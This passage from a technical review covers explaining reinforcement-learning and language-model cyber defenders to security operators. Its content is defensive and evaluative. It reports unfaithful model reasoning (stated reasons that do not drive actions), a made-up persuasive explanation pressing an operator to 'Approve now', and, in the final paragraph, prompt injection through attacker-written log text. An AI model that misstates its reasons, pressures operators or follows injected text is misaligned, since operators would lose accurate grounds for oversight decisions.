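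The explanation also lists the disadvantages that make every chosen advantage necessary. To find them, the software adds up all the chosen advantages except the smallest, then looks for the fewest disadvantages whose total exceeds that sum. If there is only one chosen advantage, the sum is zero, so any one disadvantage is enough and the tie-breaking rule picks the largest. The operator could then read: "Isolation is better than monitoring for security, although it disrupts more work. It is better than rebuilding for availability, although it is slightly less secure."

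The explanation depends on how finely the engineer divides the reward. Suppose she splits security into one part for the workstation and one for the database server, and isolation has an advantage of 3.5 over monitoring on each. Neither exceeds 4, so the explanation needs both. If one is left out, the remaining advantage is 3.5. The availability disadvantage of 3 doesn't exceed that, so the explanation must also mention action cost. The explanation grows from two reasons to four, although the totals and the defender's choice stay the same. It's probably best to decide before training on parts that operators would want to compare.

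The definition also has a small gap when isolation is better than the alternative on every part. The disadvantages then add up to zero, so the listed advantages must add up to more than zero. Juozapaitis and colleagues want both lists to be empty in this case, but an empty list adds up to exactly zero. A tool should treat this as a special case and tell the operator that isolation is better in every respect.

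Milani and colleagues think that explanations of this kind may help laypeople see how an agent's objectives influence its decisions, but that making them actionable takes further steps. One such step for the workstation would be to show how much the preferences would have to change for the defender to choose differently. If availability counted w times as much, isolation would be worth −3 − 3w and monitoring would still be worth −9, so monitoring would be better once w passed 2. An operator who knows that the workstation belongs to a hospital pharmacist could use that threshold. It is only approximate because a defender retrained with the new weight might also behave differently later.

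### When the parts decide the action

If the defender picks the action with the highest sum, as a DQN with separate heads does, the parts are the numbers that produced the choice. The explanation then has high fidelity for the comparison between actions, even if the defender's estimates about the network are wrong. It doesn't show why the security head outputs −9 for monitoring. An analyst could investigate that by applying Shapley values to that head, and Saulières lists several studies that combine decomposition with other methods.

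Many cyber defenders use PPO, in which a separate policy network chooses the action. PPO usually estimates the value of the whole situation, not of each action. Splitting that estimate by reward component could show that the defender predicts availability problems, but not whether isolation or monitoring would cause more of them.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explain how to add separate action values to methods that have a policy network. The value network gets one output for each part of the reward, and each output learns from its own part. Training improves the policy using the sum of these outputs, so the policy and the sum should mostly agree. But the policy network chooses the action, and it can lag behind the values or fit them badly. If the policy gives isolation a probability of 0.85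 while the summed values are highest for monitoring, a chart of the values would explain an action the defender didn't choose. An engineer should record how often this happens, and the operator's screen should show a warning when it does.

MacGlashan and colleagues also measure each part's influence, which is how far the preferred action moves when they remove that part. Their agents control simulated motors, but the idea also works for the workstation. Without the security part, monitoring would be the best action, and without availability, isolation and rebuilding would tie. The defender would still isolate without action cost, so that part has no influence on the choice. If an intruder has already stolen some records and this adds −20 to the security value of every action, the −20 will produce the longest bar in the chart without affecting the decision. A chart of the differences between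 actions is therefore usually more useful to an operator than a chart of raw values.

The parts of a reward can also reveal that an agent is following the wrong goal. In the moon-landing task, part of the reward was shaping, meaning small rewards that guide learning, such as one for slowing down. Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that shaping determined nearly all of the agent's decisions, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. A defender could similarly isolate machines mainly to earn a small reward for clearing alerts.

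Bates and colleagues, in their work on cyber defense, mention a safe form of shaping that adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any score for how promising a state is. If Φ is zero when the episode ends, these terms add up to the same expected total whatever action the agent takes now. They should therefore cancel out when two actions are compared, so a long shaping bar suggests that the shaping is influencing the choice.

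### Learning a readable reward from people

Engineers may not know how many minutes of an employee's lost time are as bad as one minute of an intruder's access. An algorithm can estimate this from analysts' judgments. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes a method that turns people's instructions into a readable reward that gives frequent feedback.

A reward tree is a set of yes-or-no questions that lead to a number. A tree for the workstation defender might first ask whether an intruder controls a server and, if so, give −10. If not, it might ask whether an employee has lost access during business hours, and give −2 or 0. To learn such a tree, the algorithm shows analysts pairs of recorded episodes and asks which one they prefer. A common formula for the probability that they prefer episode A to episode B is

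P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the tree gives each episode. If these are −2 and −4, the tree predicts that analysts will prefer A 88 percent of the time. The algorithm adjusts the questions and the numbers until such predictions match the analysts' answers as well as possible. A manager could then read the tree and notice, for example, that it charges nothing for isolating the payroll server on payday. But a short tree can't express everything analysts care about, and a long one is hard to read.

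Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make a given set of decisions sensible. In the linear version, the reward is a weighted sum of a few measured quantities, and people interpret it by reading the weights. Suppose an analyst isolated one machine to prevent an expected two hours of intruder access, even though this meant losing four hours of work. She left another machine connected when isolating it would have prevented one hour of access but meant losing five hours of work. The first decision makes sense if an hour of access is at least twice as bad as an hour of lost work, and the second if it is at most five times as bad.

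Any ratio between two and five fits both decisions equally well. Giving both quantities a weight of zero also fits, because every decision is then equally good. An algorithm that reports a ratio of three therefore depends on an additional assumption, so the tool should show the whole range.

Both methods describe the preferences of the people who supplied the data, which may differ from what a defender learns when it trains on the resulting reward. An engineer could instead fit a linear reward to the defender's own past decisions, then test whether it predicts decisions left out of the fitting. But this would make the defender's mistakes look deliberate. If the defender wrongly isolates the same server every Friday, the fitted reward might include a preference for isolating that server.

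Milani and colleagues also describe a 2021 method by Bica and others that models an expert's reward as preferences over the outcomes of alternative actions, to explain the trade-offs. Cyber defenders mostly train on rewards hand-written by engineers, so it isn't clear how well any of these methods would work in a security operations center.

### Whether readable rewards cost performance

Splitting an existing reward leaves its total unchanged, so the best policy should stay the same. But learning gets harder because the network has to estimate several values instead of one. MacGlashan and colleagues tested the soft actor-critic algorithm across eight simulated control tasks and found that a simple split version performed significantly worse than the undivided one.

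They recovered the lost performance with two changes. Soft actor-critic trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value. The simple split version chose the lower estimate separately for each part of the reward, which made it too pessimistic, so the improved version takes all its values from whichever network has the lower total. The researchers also adjusted the updates so that learning one part would interfere less with learning another. With both changes, the split version did slightly better overall than the undivided one, although its scores varied more. The tests used robot-like control tasks, so a team building a network defender should repeat the comparison.

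Adding new terms to the reward to make explanations richer is riskier, because it changes what the defender is trained to achieve. The most relevant evidence comes from Bates and colleagues, who compared dense rewards, which combine many rewards and penalties at each step, with sparse ones, which give a reward or penalty only when the network is in one or two specific conditions, such as having no compromised hosts. They trained each defender 25 times and tested every trained policy on 1,000 episodes. To compare policies trained on different rewards, they counted the compromised hosts at each step, including any that the attacker held only briefly during the step.

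In Yawning Titan, with networks of 2 to 50 machines and the option of placing decoys, PPO defenders trained on the two best sparse rewards averaged 2.0 and 2.7 compromised hosts, compared with more than 6 for those trained on the two dense rewards. The differences were much smaller in MiniCAGE, a lighter version of CAGE 2. Its positive sparse reward gave +1 when the network was free of compromise and the attacker was still among the user machines. Its negative sparse reward gave −1 when the attacker disrupted the operational server, and its mixed reward combined the two.

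| Reward in MiniCAGE | Compromised hosts per step | Same, in the worst 5% of tests | Server disruptions per episode | Restores per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 66 |
| Sparse, mixed | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 | 75 |
| Sparse, negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 | 29 |
| Default (dense) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 86 |

Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards that match the defender's goal, as long as the agent encounters them often enough to learn. Their case is strong for Yawning Titan but weaker for MiniCAGE. There, the positive sparse reward led to slightly fewer compromised hosts on average, but the default reward did better in the worst cases and almost entirely prevented disruptions of the server. An organization that mainly wants to keep that server running would have good reason to prefer the default.

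The table also shows that operators can't reliably predict a defender's behavior from its reward alone. The negative sparse reward penalizes only disruption of the operational server, yet the policy trained on it allowed more disruptions than any other. Bates and colleagues explain that the penalty becomes rarer as the defender improves, so the defender has less and less to learn from. The default policy also restored machines most often, even though the default reward penalizes every restore and the sparse ones don't.

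Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards can teach defenders to use disruptive actions sparingly. This holds in MiniCAGE, but in Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, the two best policies trained with sparse rewards restored a machine on all 100 steps of an episode. The policy trained with the more complex dense reward made 81 restores. Their measure counts compromised hosts but not interrupted work, so a defender that constantly restores machines can still get a perfect score.

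The study doesn't measure what is lost by requiring readable rewards, because all of its rewards were readable. A sparse reward is the easiest to read, but it can't show an operator how the defender weighed security against availability, because it has no term for availability. A dense reward has such terms, but their sizes may be arbitrary. Yawning Titan's published reward subtracts 10 for isolating a machine and 1 for restoring it, and Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for these amounts. A chart that used them would make restoring a machine look far less disruptive than isolating it, although in a real office the opposite is often true.

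An engineer could train the defender on a sparse reward and still try to show operators the expected disruption by adding separate heads that learn to predict interrupted work and staff time. These heads would have a weight of zero, so they wouldn't affect the policy, and the screen shouldn't present their predictions as reasons for the defender's choice.

### Training a defender to be explainable

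*DeepXplain* (Phan and Bauschert, 2026) makes the quality of explanations part of the training objective. Its defender works from a provenance graph, a record of which programs started other programs, used files or communicated over the network. One neural network summarizes the graph, another estimates which stage an attack has reached, and a third combines this information over time into a running summary, which a PPO policy uses to choose an action.

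The system highlights the parts of the graph that matter most to the estimated attack stage. It also uses gradients to score earlier time steps, and to score how strongly each number in the running summary affects the probability of the chosen action. Training then compares two lists of scores. The list φ_policy describes what the policy responds to, and φ_XAI combines the highlighted parts of the graph with the estimated attack stage. The alignment loss is the squared distance between them:

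L_align = ‖φ_policy − φ_XAI‖²

The loss is small when the policy responds to the same evidence that supports the estimated stage. Phan and Bauschert also define a confidence score for the explanation:

Conf = 0.4 C_graph + 0.2 C_temp + 0.4 C_policy

C_graph is the share of the graph's total importance that belongs to the highlighted parts. C_temp is high when a few time steps have most of the importance. C_policy measures how similar the two lists of scores are, so it largely repeats the alignment loss. The full training objective is

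J = J_RL − 0.1 L_align + 0.05 Conf

where J_RL is the ordinary objective of earning reward.

Phan and Bauschert tested the system on an enterprise testbed with scripted attacks and ordinary background activity, and averaged the results over ten runs. They compared it with DeepStage, their earlier defender, which is trained without explanation terms. To compare explanations, they attached the same explanation tools to DeepStage after training.

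| Measure | DeepStage | DeepXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 score across attack stages | 0.887 | 0.915 |
| Attacks stopped before a critical stage | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Explanation confidence | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Explanation fidelity | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Share of the graph needed for an explanation | 0.46 | 0.31 |

The F1 score combines precision (how many detections are correct) with recall (how many real cases the system finds). Both F1 and the number of attacks stopped improved, which suggests that the explanation terms didn't harm the defense on this testbed and may have helped it. F1 fell to 0.900 when Phan and Bauschert removed the alignment loss, and to 0.910 when they removed the confidence reward. They don't report how much the results varied between runs, so a difference of 0.005 may be due to chance.

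The rise in explanation confidence is weak evidence because the training objective rewards confidence directly. Without that reward, confidence was 0.74, close to DeepStage's 0.71. One part of the score, C_graph, should also rarely be below 0.9, because the system highlights enough of the graph to cover at least 90 percent of its importance.

Fidelity is more informative, since it isn't in the objective. Phan and Bauschert removed the highlighted evidence and measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction dropped, but they don't make clear whether the prediction was the attack stage or the chosen action. An operator who has to approve isolating a workstation needs the test for the action, because the evidence that led the system to infer that an intruder was moving between machines may not explain why it chose to isolate the workstation instead of blocking a password.

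The explanation terms could also have unwanted effects. C_temp is 1 if a single time step has all the importance and 0 if every step matters equally, so it will tend to be low for a slow attack that leaves small traces over many hours, which is the kind of attack Phan and Bauschert designed the system for. The defender could learn to prefer actions that are easier to explain. Raising confidence from 0.3 to 0.9 adds 0.03 to the objective, which could change which action the defender chooses when two options score about the same. An attacker also has fewer traces to hide if the policy relies on fewer pieces of evidence.

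Phan and Bauschert argue that their training makes the defender rely on causes rather than misleading correlations. To support this, they would need to test the defender on attacks in which the usual correlations no longer hold. They also don't report wrongly isolated machines or interrupted work, and no analysts used the explanations.

### Using an explanation score to hold back actions

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, uses an explanation score to decide whether an action may run without human approval. The system has two policies. One acts to stop threats, while a more cautious one opposes disruptive actions backed by too little evidence. A causal graph learned from past data limits both to sensible sequences of steps, so they can't go straight from an alert to declaring the threat over.

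The Explainability-Transparency Score is a weighted sum that ranges from 0 to 1:

ETS = w₁ Clarity + w₂ Completeness + w₃ Confidence

Clarity is higher when a few inputs dominate the attribution and slightly varying the inputs doesn't change the ranking of actions. Completeness is higher when the system has processed many similar situations. Confidence is higher when the threat-stopping policy clearly favors one action and the cautious policy favors the same one. If the score is too low or the two policies differ too much, a person decides.

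Unlike DeepXplain's bonus, this kind of check doesn't reward the defender for choosing actions that are easy to explain. It can still delay a necessary isolation while the intruder moves on. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad prove that the check can't increase the number of disruptive false alarms, but this is true of any rule that only blocks actions, including one that blocks all of them.

A wrong action can get a high score. Suppose both policies have learned to treat a weekly backup as an intrusion. The situation is familiar, one input dominates and the policies agree, so the score would probably be high and the server would go offline every Friday without anyone's approval. Two components of the score also conflict, because clarity is higher when the attribution concentrates on a few inputs and completeness depends partly on how varied the attribution is. An operator can't tell from a score of 0.82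 which of these was high, so the screen should show the components separately.

The paper contains contradictions that an engineer would need to resolve. One passage includes the score in the training objective, but another says that the interface that computes it doesn't modify learning, and the training procedure doesn't use it. The procedure for live incidents also allows the system to act before it calculates the score, so the employee could lose her connection before the operator sees any explanation.

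Zhang, Goel and Ahmad tested how well the system could tell attacks from normal activity in recorded traffic from internet-connected devices. It wrongly flagged 1.8 percent of normal cases, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 percent for three other detectors. They also tested it without the causal graph and without each of the policies, but not without the explanation score, so the results don't show what the score adds. They report that high scores go together with agreement between the policies, which is expected because agreement is part of how the score is calculated. They acknowledge that the score still needs testing with people and in real operations.

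An organization could instead base the approval rule on how much disruption an action is likely to cause. In the workstation example, it could require approval for any action with an availability value below −2, however clear the explanation is. An operator would then have to approve isolation (−3) and rebuilding (−6), while monitoring could continue without approval.

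## Turning the evidence into language with a language model

An operator with a minute to approve an isolation won't work through Shapley values, step scores and separate action values. She needs a few sentences, which software has to write. The stated reason may come from tests of the policy, from a template an engineer wrote months earlier, or from a language model's general knowledge of attacks, and she can't tell which from the wording.

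### Four designs

| Design | Where the stated reason comes from | Can an engineer tie it to the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Values from the evidence record, inside sentences an engineer wrote in advance | Yes, if the values come from tests of the policy |
| Language model given only the state and action | The model's guess about why a defender would act that way | Only by testing the guess afterwards |
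| Language model given a checked evidence record | The logs, attributions and reruns in the record | Yes, as far as the record matches the policy |
| Language model as the defender | Text the model writes alongside its own action | There is no separate policy, and the text may not match what drove the choice |

A template is a sentence with gaps that software fills in with the machine, the observation and the time, such as "The defender isolated WS-14, mainly because of the database connection at 14:06". Filling it in is almost instant and can't invent an event, but the result can still include a false reason. If an engineer has added "to stop an intruder from spreading" to the sentence for isolation, every operator will read that, whatever the policy responded to. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) also criticizes fixed templates for making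 interactions rigid.

An explanation that a language model generates from only the state and the action is a guess at why the policy chose that action. The original workstation policy and the retrained one both gave isolation a probability of 0.85 for the same observation, but only the retrained one responded strongly to the credential alert. The language model would receive the same input for both policies, so if it gave the same main cause each time, it would be wrong about one of them.

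An evidence record includes attribution scores, results from rerunning the policy with some inputs hidden, and the values of the alternative actions. Software can check that every log entry in the record exists and that the saved policy still chooses the same action for the saved observation. The language model then only has to put known results into words, not work out what caused the action.

### What happens when the model has to guess

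Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, measured how much the input matters. They wrote the agents' behavior by hand, so they knew the true reasons for it. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, one type of agent cleared rubble as soon as it found any, and another explored every room first. In some situations, both would take the same next step.

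GPT-4 explained these steps from three kinds of input: a description of the task alone, samples of the agent's states and actions, or a decision path. To get the path, the researchers trained a decision tree to imitate the agent, then followed the branches that led to its action. For the exploring agent, the path contained only checks for unexplored rooms, which showed that the agent was ignoring visible rubble.

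When given the path, GPT-4 correctly named the exploring agent's strategy in 90 percent of 20 ambiguous cases. With the other two inputs it never did, because it assumed that the agent was trying to rescue people. It sometimes invented more facts when given samples of behavior than when given none, apparently because its answers were more cautious without them. A language model could easily assume a sensible goal for a network defender too, and report that it isolates machines to contain an intruder when it does so mainly to earn a small reward for clearing alerts.

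The decision path has limits too. GPT-4 identified the exploring agent's immediate goal in only 35 percent of the ambiguous cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not represent how the agent decides. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, like people's theories about their pets. That may be fine for a household robot, but it's a weak standard for an operator deciding whether to cut off an employee's access. The tree that Nyberg and colleagues trained to imitate a network defender didn't fully represent it, and hand-written agents are probably easier to imitate than neural networks.

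Other researchers summarize a whole policy. For *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) ran each agent for 50 episodes in small grid worlds, turned its observations and actions into sentences with hand-written rules, and had GPT-4 Turbo summarize them. They generated ten summaries per agent and kept the one fifth closest to the average, as a compromise between general and specific summaries. The summaries agreed substantially with those of six experts.

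According to one summary, an agent turns toward the nearest key or door and may be following a rule of minimizing distance. Anyone can check the first claim against the recorded episodes, but the second is a guess about the policy. A summary like this could help a tier 3 analyst notice a defender's habits, but could not explain them.

A language model can also run those tests on request. *TalkToAgent* (2025) presents a system in which language models match a user's question to a suitable explanation tool and report the result. The paper demonstrates this on a system of four water tanks. With a similar system for cyber defence, an operator who asked "What if the defender had monitored instead?" would get an answer based on a calculation, although the language model could still pick the wrong tool or misreport its output.

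In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used AI feedback to train a language model to write better explanations of an agent's decisions. Evaluators could predict the decisions more accurately from these explanations. Prediction is a useful test because it compares the text with real behavior. But a statement such as "the agent isolates this server every Friday" would predict the next isolation very well without explaining why the agent does it.

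### DeepFaith step by step

*DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) presents the most detailed example of a language model working from an evidence record in network defense. Its system uses evidence from DeepXplain to write incident reports about the actions of an existing reinforcement-learning defender. In the paper's worked example, an attacker runs a password-stealing script on a workstation, then uses the stolen password to run commands on a database server. The defender isolates the workstation's network interface.

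The evidence record has six parts:

- The estimated probability of each attack stage. In the example, lateral movement (spreading from machine to machine) gets 0.78.
- The running summary of observations that the policy uses to choose an action.
- The chosen action.
- The most important part of the provenance graph, which links the script to the password file, a remote-execution tool and a network connection.
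- The most important times, such as 10:32:15 and 10:33:02.
- A rationale for the action.

Fixed software, without a language model, serializes this record into four text fields covering the attack stage, the times, the graph and the action. Each link in the graph becomes a short statement that one thing acted on another, for example that a script read a password file. The policy's running summary has no field of its own, presumably because it is a list of numbers that would mean nothing to a reader. That summary is the policy's direct input, so without a field for it, the report's connection to the policy depends heavily on the rationale.

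The prompt instructs the language model to write an incident report and avoid unsupported claims. It also includes the four fields and the probability of the most likely attack stage, which guides how cautiously the model words the report. The model is LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023. Its report gives a summary, a timeline and the reason for the action in at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

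Software then splits the report into single claims and looks for each one among the facts in the record. The grounding score, which Phan and colleagues call faithfulness, is

F = supported claims / all claims

If F is below 0.8, the language model writes the report again. In the worked example, F is 0.83, as it would be if five of six claims were supported, so the report goes to the analyst. Phan and colleagues don't explain how the software extracts or matches claims. A loose match might accept "the attacker stole the administrator's password" when the record shows only that a script read a file.

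They also give a training objective that penalizes unsupported claims, but they approximated it through the prompt, the length limit and the final check instead of training the language model on it.

### What the grounding score measures

Phan and colleagues compared DeepFaith with a template, the same language model given the raw evidence, and that model instructed to reason step by step first. They averaged the results over ten runs on a testbed with scripted attacks and analyzed the errors in 200 reports.

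| Method | Grounding | Rate of invented events | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.72 | 5.2% | 120 |
| Plain language model | 0.68 | 21.4% | 180 |
| Language model that reasons first | 0.75 | 15.8% | 200 |
| DeepFaith | 0.92 | 6.1% | 130 |

Temporal consistency, the share of reported events whose timestamps appear in the record, was 0.60 for the plain language model and 0.88 for DeepFaith. About one in eight events reported by DeepFaith still had a timestamp that wasn't in the record.

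The abstract also reports that the rate of unsupported claims fell from 0.32 to 0.08. This restates the rise in grounding from 0.68 to 0.92, because the unsupported-claim rate is one minus grounding.

The template's score is hard to explain. A template copies its values straight from the record, so nearly all its claims should be supported, yet 28 percent were scored as unsupported. Phan and colleagues define invented events and unsupported claims the same way, as claims that match nothing in the record, but the template does slightly better than DeepFaith on invented events. The template's clearest weakness was leaving things out, with a 22.5 percent rate of missing critical evidence. The results therefore support using a language model for fuller reports, but they don't establish that it is more accurate than a template.

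The plain language model is also a weak comparison, since it received neither the serialized fields nor the instruction to stick to them. DeepFaith scored 0.86 without its final check, so most of the improvement came before that step. The check added another 0.06, which is partly expected because it uses the evaluation's own score to decide which reports to reject. If the scoring software wrongly accepts a kind of claim, both the check and the evaluation will miss the error.

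Four smaller language models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, scored between 0.84 and 0.90. A security operations center might therefore be able to run such a system on its own hardware, without sending incident data to an outside company. But Phan and colleagues don't say how long the system takes to write a report, and nobody rated the reports or used them to make a decision.

Most importantly, the grounding score measures whether a report agrees with the record, not whether it correctly explains the policy's behavior. Suppose the record's rationale gives the credential alert as the main cause, but the policy was responding to the database connection. A report that repeats the mistake gets full marks for that claim, while one that correctly identifies the connection loses a point.

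Even a grounding score of 0.92 leaves many reports with an error. If a report has ten claims, each has a 92 percent chance of support and errors are independent, the chance that all ten have support is

0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

So 57 percent of such reports would contain at least one unsupported claim. For 95 percent of ten-claim reports to contain none, each claim would need a 99.5 percent chance of being supported.

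Errors may not be independent, since a language model that misunderstands an incident could get several things wrong at once. DeepFaith's check limits this clustering, because a ten-claim report with three unsupported claims would score only 0.7 and fail. If every report had ten claims and the system kept rewriting until one passed, an average of 0.8 unsupported claims per report would leave between 20 and 60 percent of reports with none. The share would be 20 percent if each flawed report had one unsupported claim, and 60 percent if each had two.

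Shorter reports help, since the chance that every claim has support rises to 72 percent when there are only four. Removing or marking each unsupported sentence, instead of accepting any report that scores at least 0.8, would probably help more. An unsupported timestamp is a nuisance, but an unsupported statement that someone has reset the password could lead an operator to reconnect a compromised machine.

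### A good and a bad explanation

The next two explanations, both invented, describe the retrained policy's decision to isolate the workstation. The record includes the policy's output for all eight combinations of hidden inputs. In the run without the credential alert, the policy gave monitoring the highest probability.

A good explanation for a tier 1 analyst might read: "The defender proposes isolating workstation WS-14 because a credential-dumping alert fired there at 14:05 and the workstation connected to the customer database server at 14:06. Without the alert, the defender would have chosen monitoring. Isolation will disconnect the logged-in employee. Nobody has checked whether the activity is an authorized test."

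| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| The defender proposes isolating WS-14 | The policy's output |
| The alert fired at 14:05 | The sensor's log entry |
| The workstation connected to the server at 14:06 | The network log entry |
| The defender favored isolation because it observed both | Eight runs of the policy with inputs hidden |
| Without the alert, it would have chosen monitoring | One of those runs |
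| Isolation will disconnect the employee | The login record and a fixed description of the action |
| Nobody has checked for an authorized test | A field that reads "not checked" until someone looks |

A bad explanation might read: "The defender caught an intruder who had stolen an administrator's password and was heading for the customer records. Attackers almost always dump credentials before they spread, so isolation was the only safe response. The system is 85 percent certain that the workstation is compromised. Approve now to protect customer data."

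| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| The defender caught an intruder | None, because the defender can't observe who controls the workstation |
| The intruder had stolen an administrator's password | None, because the alert shows only that a program appeared to copy passwords |
| The intruder was heading for the customer records | The language model's guess, based on one connection |
| Attackers almost always dump credentials before they spread | The language model's general knowledge, which the policy may not share |
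| Isolation was the only safe response | None, and the defender's own values rate rebuilding as slightly safer |
| The system is 85 percent certain of a compromise | The policy's probability of choosing isolation, misread |

The bad version is a poor explanation of the decision because an operator couldn't learn from it what the policy had responded to. This is so even though it tells a better story, which might be true. A checker that only looked for matching numbers would accept the 85 percent, since 0.85 is in the record.

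### Letting the policy decide and the language model write

In SENTINEL-RL, Vallabhaneni and colleagues leave decisions to the policy because a language model can't hold a large company's login network in its prompt and might guess when it runs out of room. One language model, the Triage agent, writes up the case, and a second, the Critic, checks that the system has cited enough evidence. The designers assume that the language model will sometimes invent things, so they rely on the Critic, a policy auditor and a person to catch errors.

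They also report running times, which are missing for DeepFaith. The median time from the first warning to a recommendation on the screen was 6.33 seconds. The policy chose an action in 0.04 seconds, and a compressed language model with 8 billion parameters, running on ordinary processors, wrote the narrative in 3.78 seconds. The full cycle is fast enough for an operator with a minute to decide, and the system could show the proposed action before the narrative is ready.

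The separation doesn't guarantee that the narrative gives the policy's reasons. The policy chooses only among four lookups and a final verdict, so any reason the narrative gives for isolating a machine has to come from outside the policy. The policy also works from 64 numbers that summarize nearby login activity, and Vallabhaneni and colleagues don't describe any attribution that would show the Triage agent which logins mattered.

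The Critic's check took 0.07 seconds. Vallabhaneni and colleagues list this step before the narrative, so it seems to check the evidence for the action, not the finished text. They didn't measure how accurate the narratives were.

### When the language model is the defender

Letting the language model defend the network itself would remove the need to explain a separate policy. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tests this in CAGE 4, the simulator with five cooperating defenders. Software describes each defender's observation to the model in words, including the defender's last action, messages from the other defenders and any suspicious activity. The model replies with an action and a reason for it.

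The reinforcement-learning team used for comparison ran KEEP, a PPO defender from the CAGE 4 competition. Averaged over several attackers, it scored −493, while a team run by GPT-4o-mini scored −2,547. An experiment took 45.2 seconds with the reinforcement-learning team and 4,704.6 seconds with the language models, 104 times as long. That difference matters a lot for research that needs thousands of episodes, but it may matter less on a real network. If the time covers both 500-step episodes of an experiment, the five language-model defenders together needed about 4.7 seconds per step, and Du and Kiekintveld's defender acts only every five seconds.

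The scores are weak evidence about language models in general. Each experiment had only two episodes, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025. The reinforcement-learning defenders had trained on the reward, but the language models' prompt left it out to keep the situation realistic. The prompt also described restoring machines and blocking traffic as disruptive, which may have discouraged the language models from doing either.

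A language model's stated reasons can also mislead readers when the simulator never ran the actions they explain. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found that CAGE 4 silently discards any action sent to a defender that is still busy with its previous one. Castro and colleagues left the "sleep" action out of the prompt to keep the language model active, so it was probably choosing actions for busy defenders, which the simulator would have discarded. Anyone logging such reasons should also record whether each action ran.

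Castro and colleagues grouped 499 reasons from another model, o3-mini, into four clusters and concluded that the reasons showed a structured defensive strategy. Some of the reasons were wrong. The model attributed a message from defender 3 to defender 4, and it sometimes changed what an action meant. Before the researchers defined "remove" in the prompt, the model interpreted it as disconnecting a machine, but it actually ends malicious processes.

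They didn't test whether the stated reasons drove the actions, and work on other tasks suggests that we can't assume they did. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that the reasons language-model agents give for their plans may be plausible justifications that played no part in the outcome. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker in a simulator that provides a reference action for every decision. In about a third of the errors Wang could interpret from Anthropic's Haiku model, the model estimated the inputs correctly but then reached a conclusion that contradicted its own stated rule. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut such contradictions from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions. A language-model defender might write that it isolates any machine with both warning signs, note that both are present, and still choose to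 monitor the machine.

A language model's stated reason can be correct without being the reason it acted. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that training increased the agreement between a model's stated type of intervention and the correct type from 0.378 to 0.474, but warns against interpreting this as more faithful reasoning. Measurements of the model's internal activity couldn't show whether its reasoning had become more faithful, because they may have picked up the text it had just written.

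An engineer can test a language-model defender much as she would test a policy. If its stated reason for blocking traffic is a warning from defender 3, she can delete that warning and run the model again. Castro and colleagues used a setting that makes the answers vary from run to run, so she would have to repeat the test many times to separate the warning's effect from chance.

Some researchers use the language model only to guide the defender's training. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, used one to guide a PPO defender early in training, and the defender reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner. *Ask the Expert* (2026) describes a similar approach that discards the language model after training to avoid delays and security risks. The same language model may not be a reliable source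 of explanations for the finished defender, which has kept learning from its own rewards and may no longer act as the model advised.

### What can go wrong in the text

When a language model describes a list of events followed by an action, it tends to invent a causal link between them. Operators are unlikely to catch every invented cause. Zhang and colleagues asked 29 people to mark false information in explanations, and found no significant relationship between what people marked and what was false. The software should therefore delete any causal statement that it cannot link to a supporting rerun of the policy.

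Engineers can also test the finished text. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* describes a method that extracts rules from written explanations and checks whether they are correct. For the workstation, an engineer could turn "it isolates machines that have both a credential alert and a database connection" into a rule and count how often the policy follows it in recorded cases.

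Text can also mislead by leaving out a cause. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, measures how much of the total Shapley attribution a narrative covers, and reports 94 percent. In the workstation example, the alert, the connection and business hours have values of 0.475, 0.300 and −0.025. By absolute value, a text that mentions only the alert would cover 59 percent of the total, and one that also mentions the connection would cover 97 percent. A text with high coverage could still describe an effect incorrectly.

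Persuasive wording is harder to detect because each claim may have support. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, some participants realized that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy and still liked it at least as much as a better one. To avoid encouraging overreliance, an organization can have the software present the proposed action and the operator's choices in fixed wording. The language model would only describe the evidence, without urgent language or advice to approve. The prompt should also require the strongest evidence against the action, such as signs of an authorized test.

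Language models may leave out uncertainty or attach it to the wrong thing. DeepFaith adjusts its wording to the probability of the most likely attack stage, which was 0.78 in the worked example. That number doesn't show how strongly the policy favored isolation, or whether isolation was right. An operator who reads a confident report about the stage might easily become confident in the action too. It's safer for software to insert each number with a fixed label, such as "estimated chance that this is lateral movement", and to reject any text that omits a required "not checked" note.

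An attacker may be able to write part of the prompt, because logs contain text that outsiders can choose, including file names, program names, web addresses and the usernames in failed logins. A language model receives this text along with its instructions and can't reliably tell the two apart. Text that reads like an instruction could make the model leave out an event or describe an intrusion as routine maintenance.

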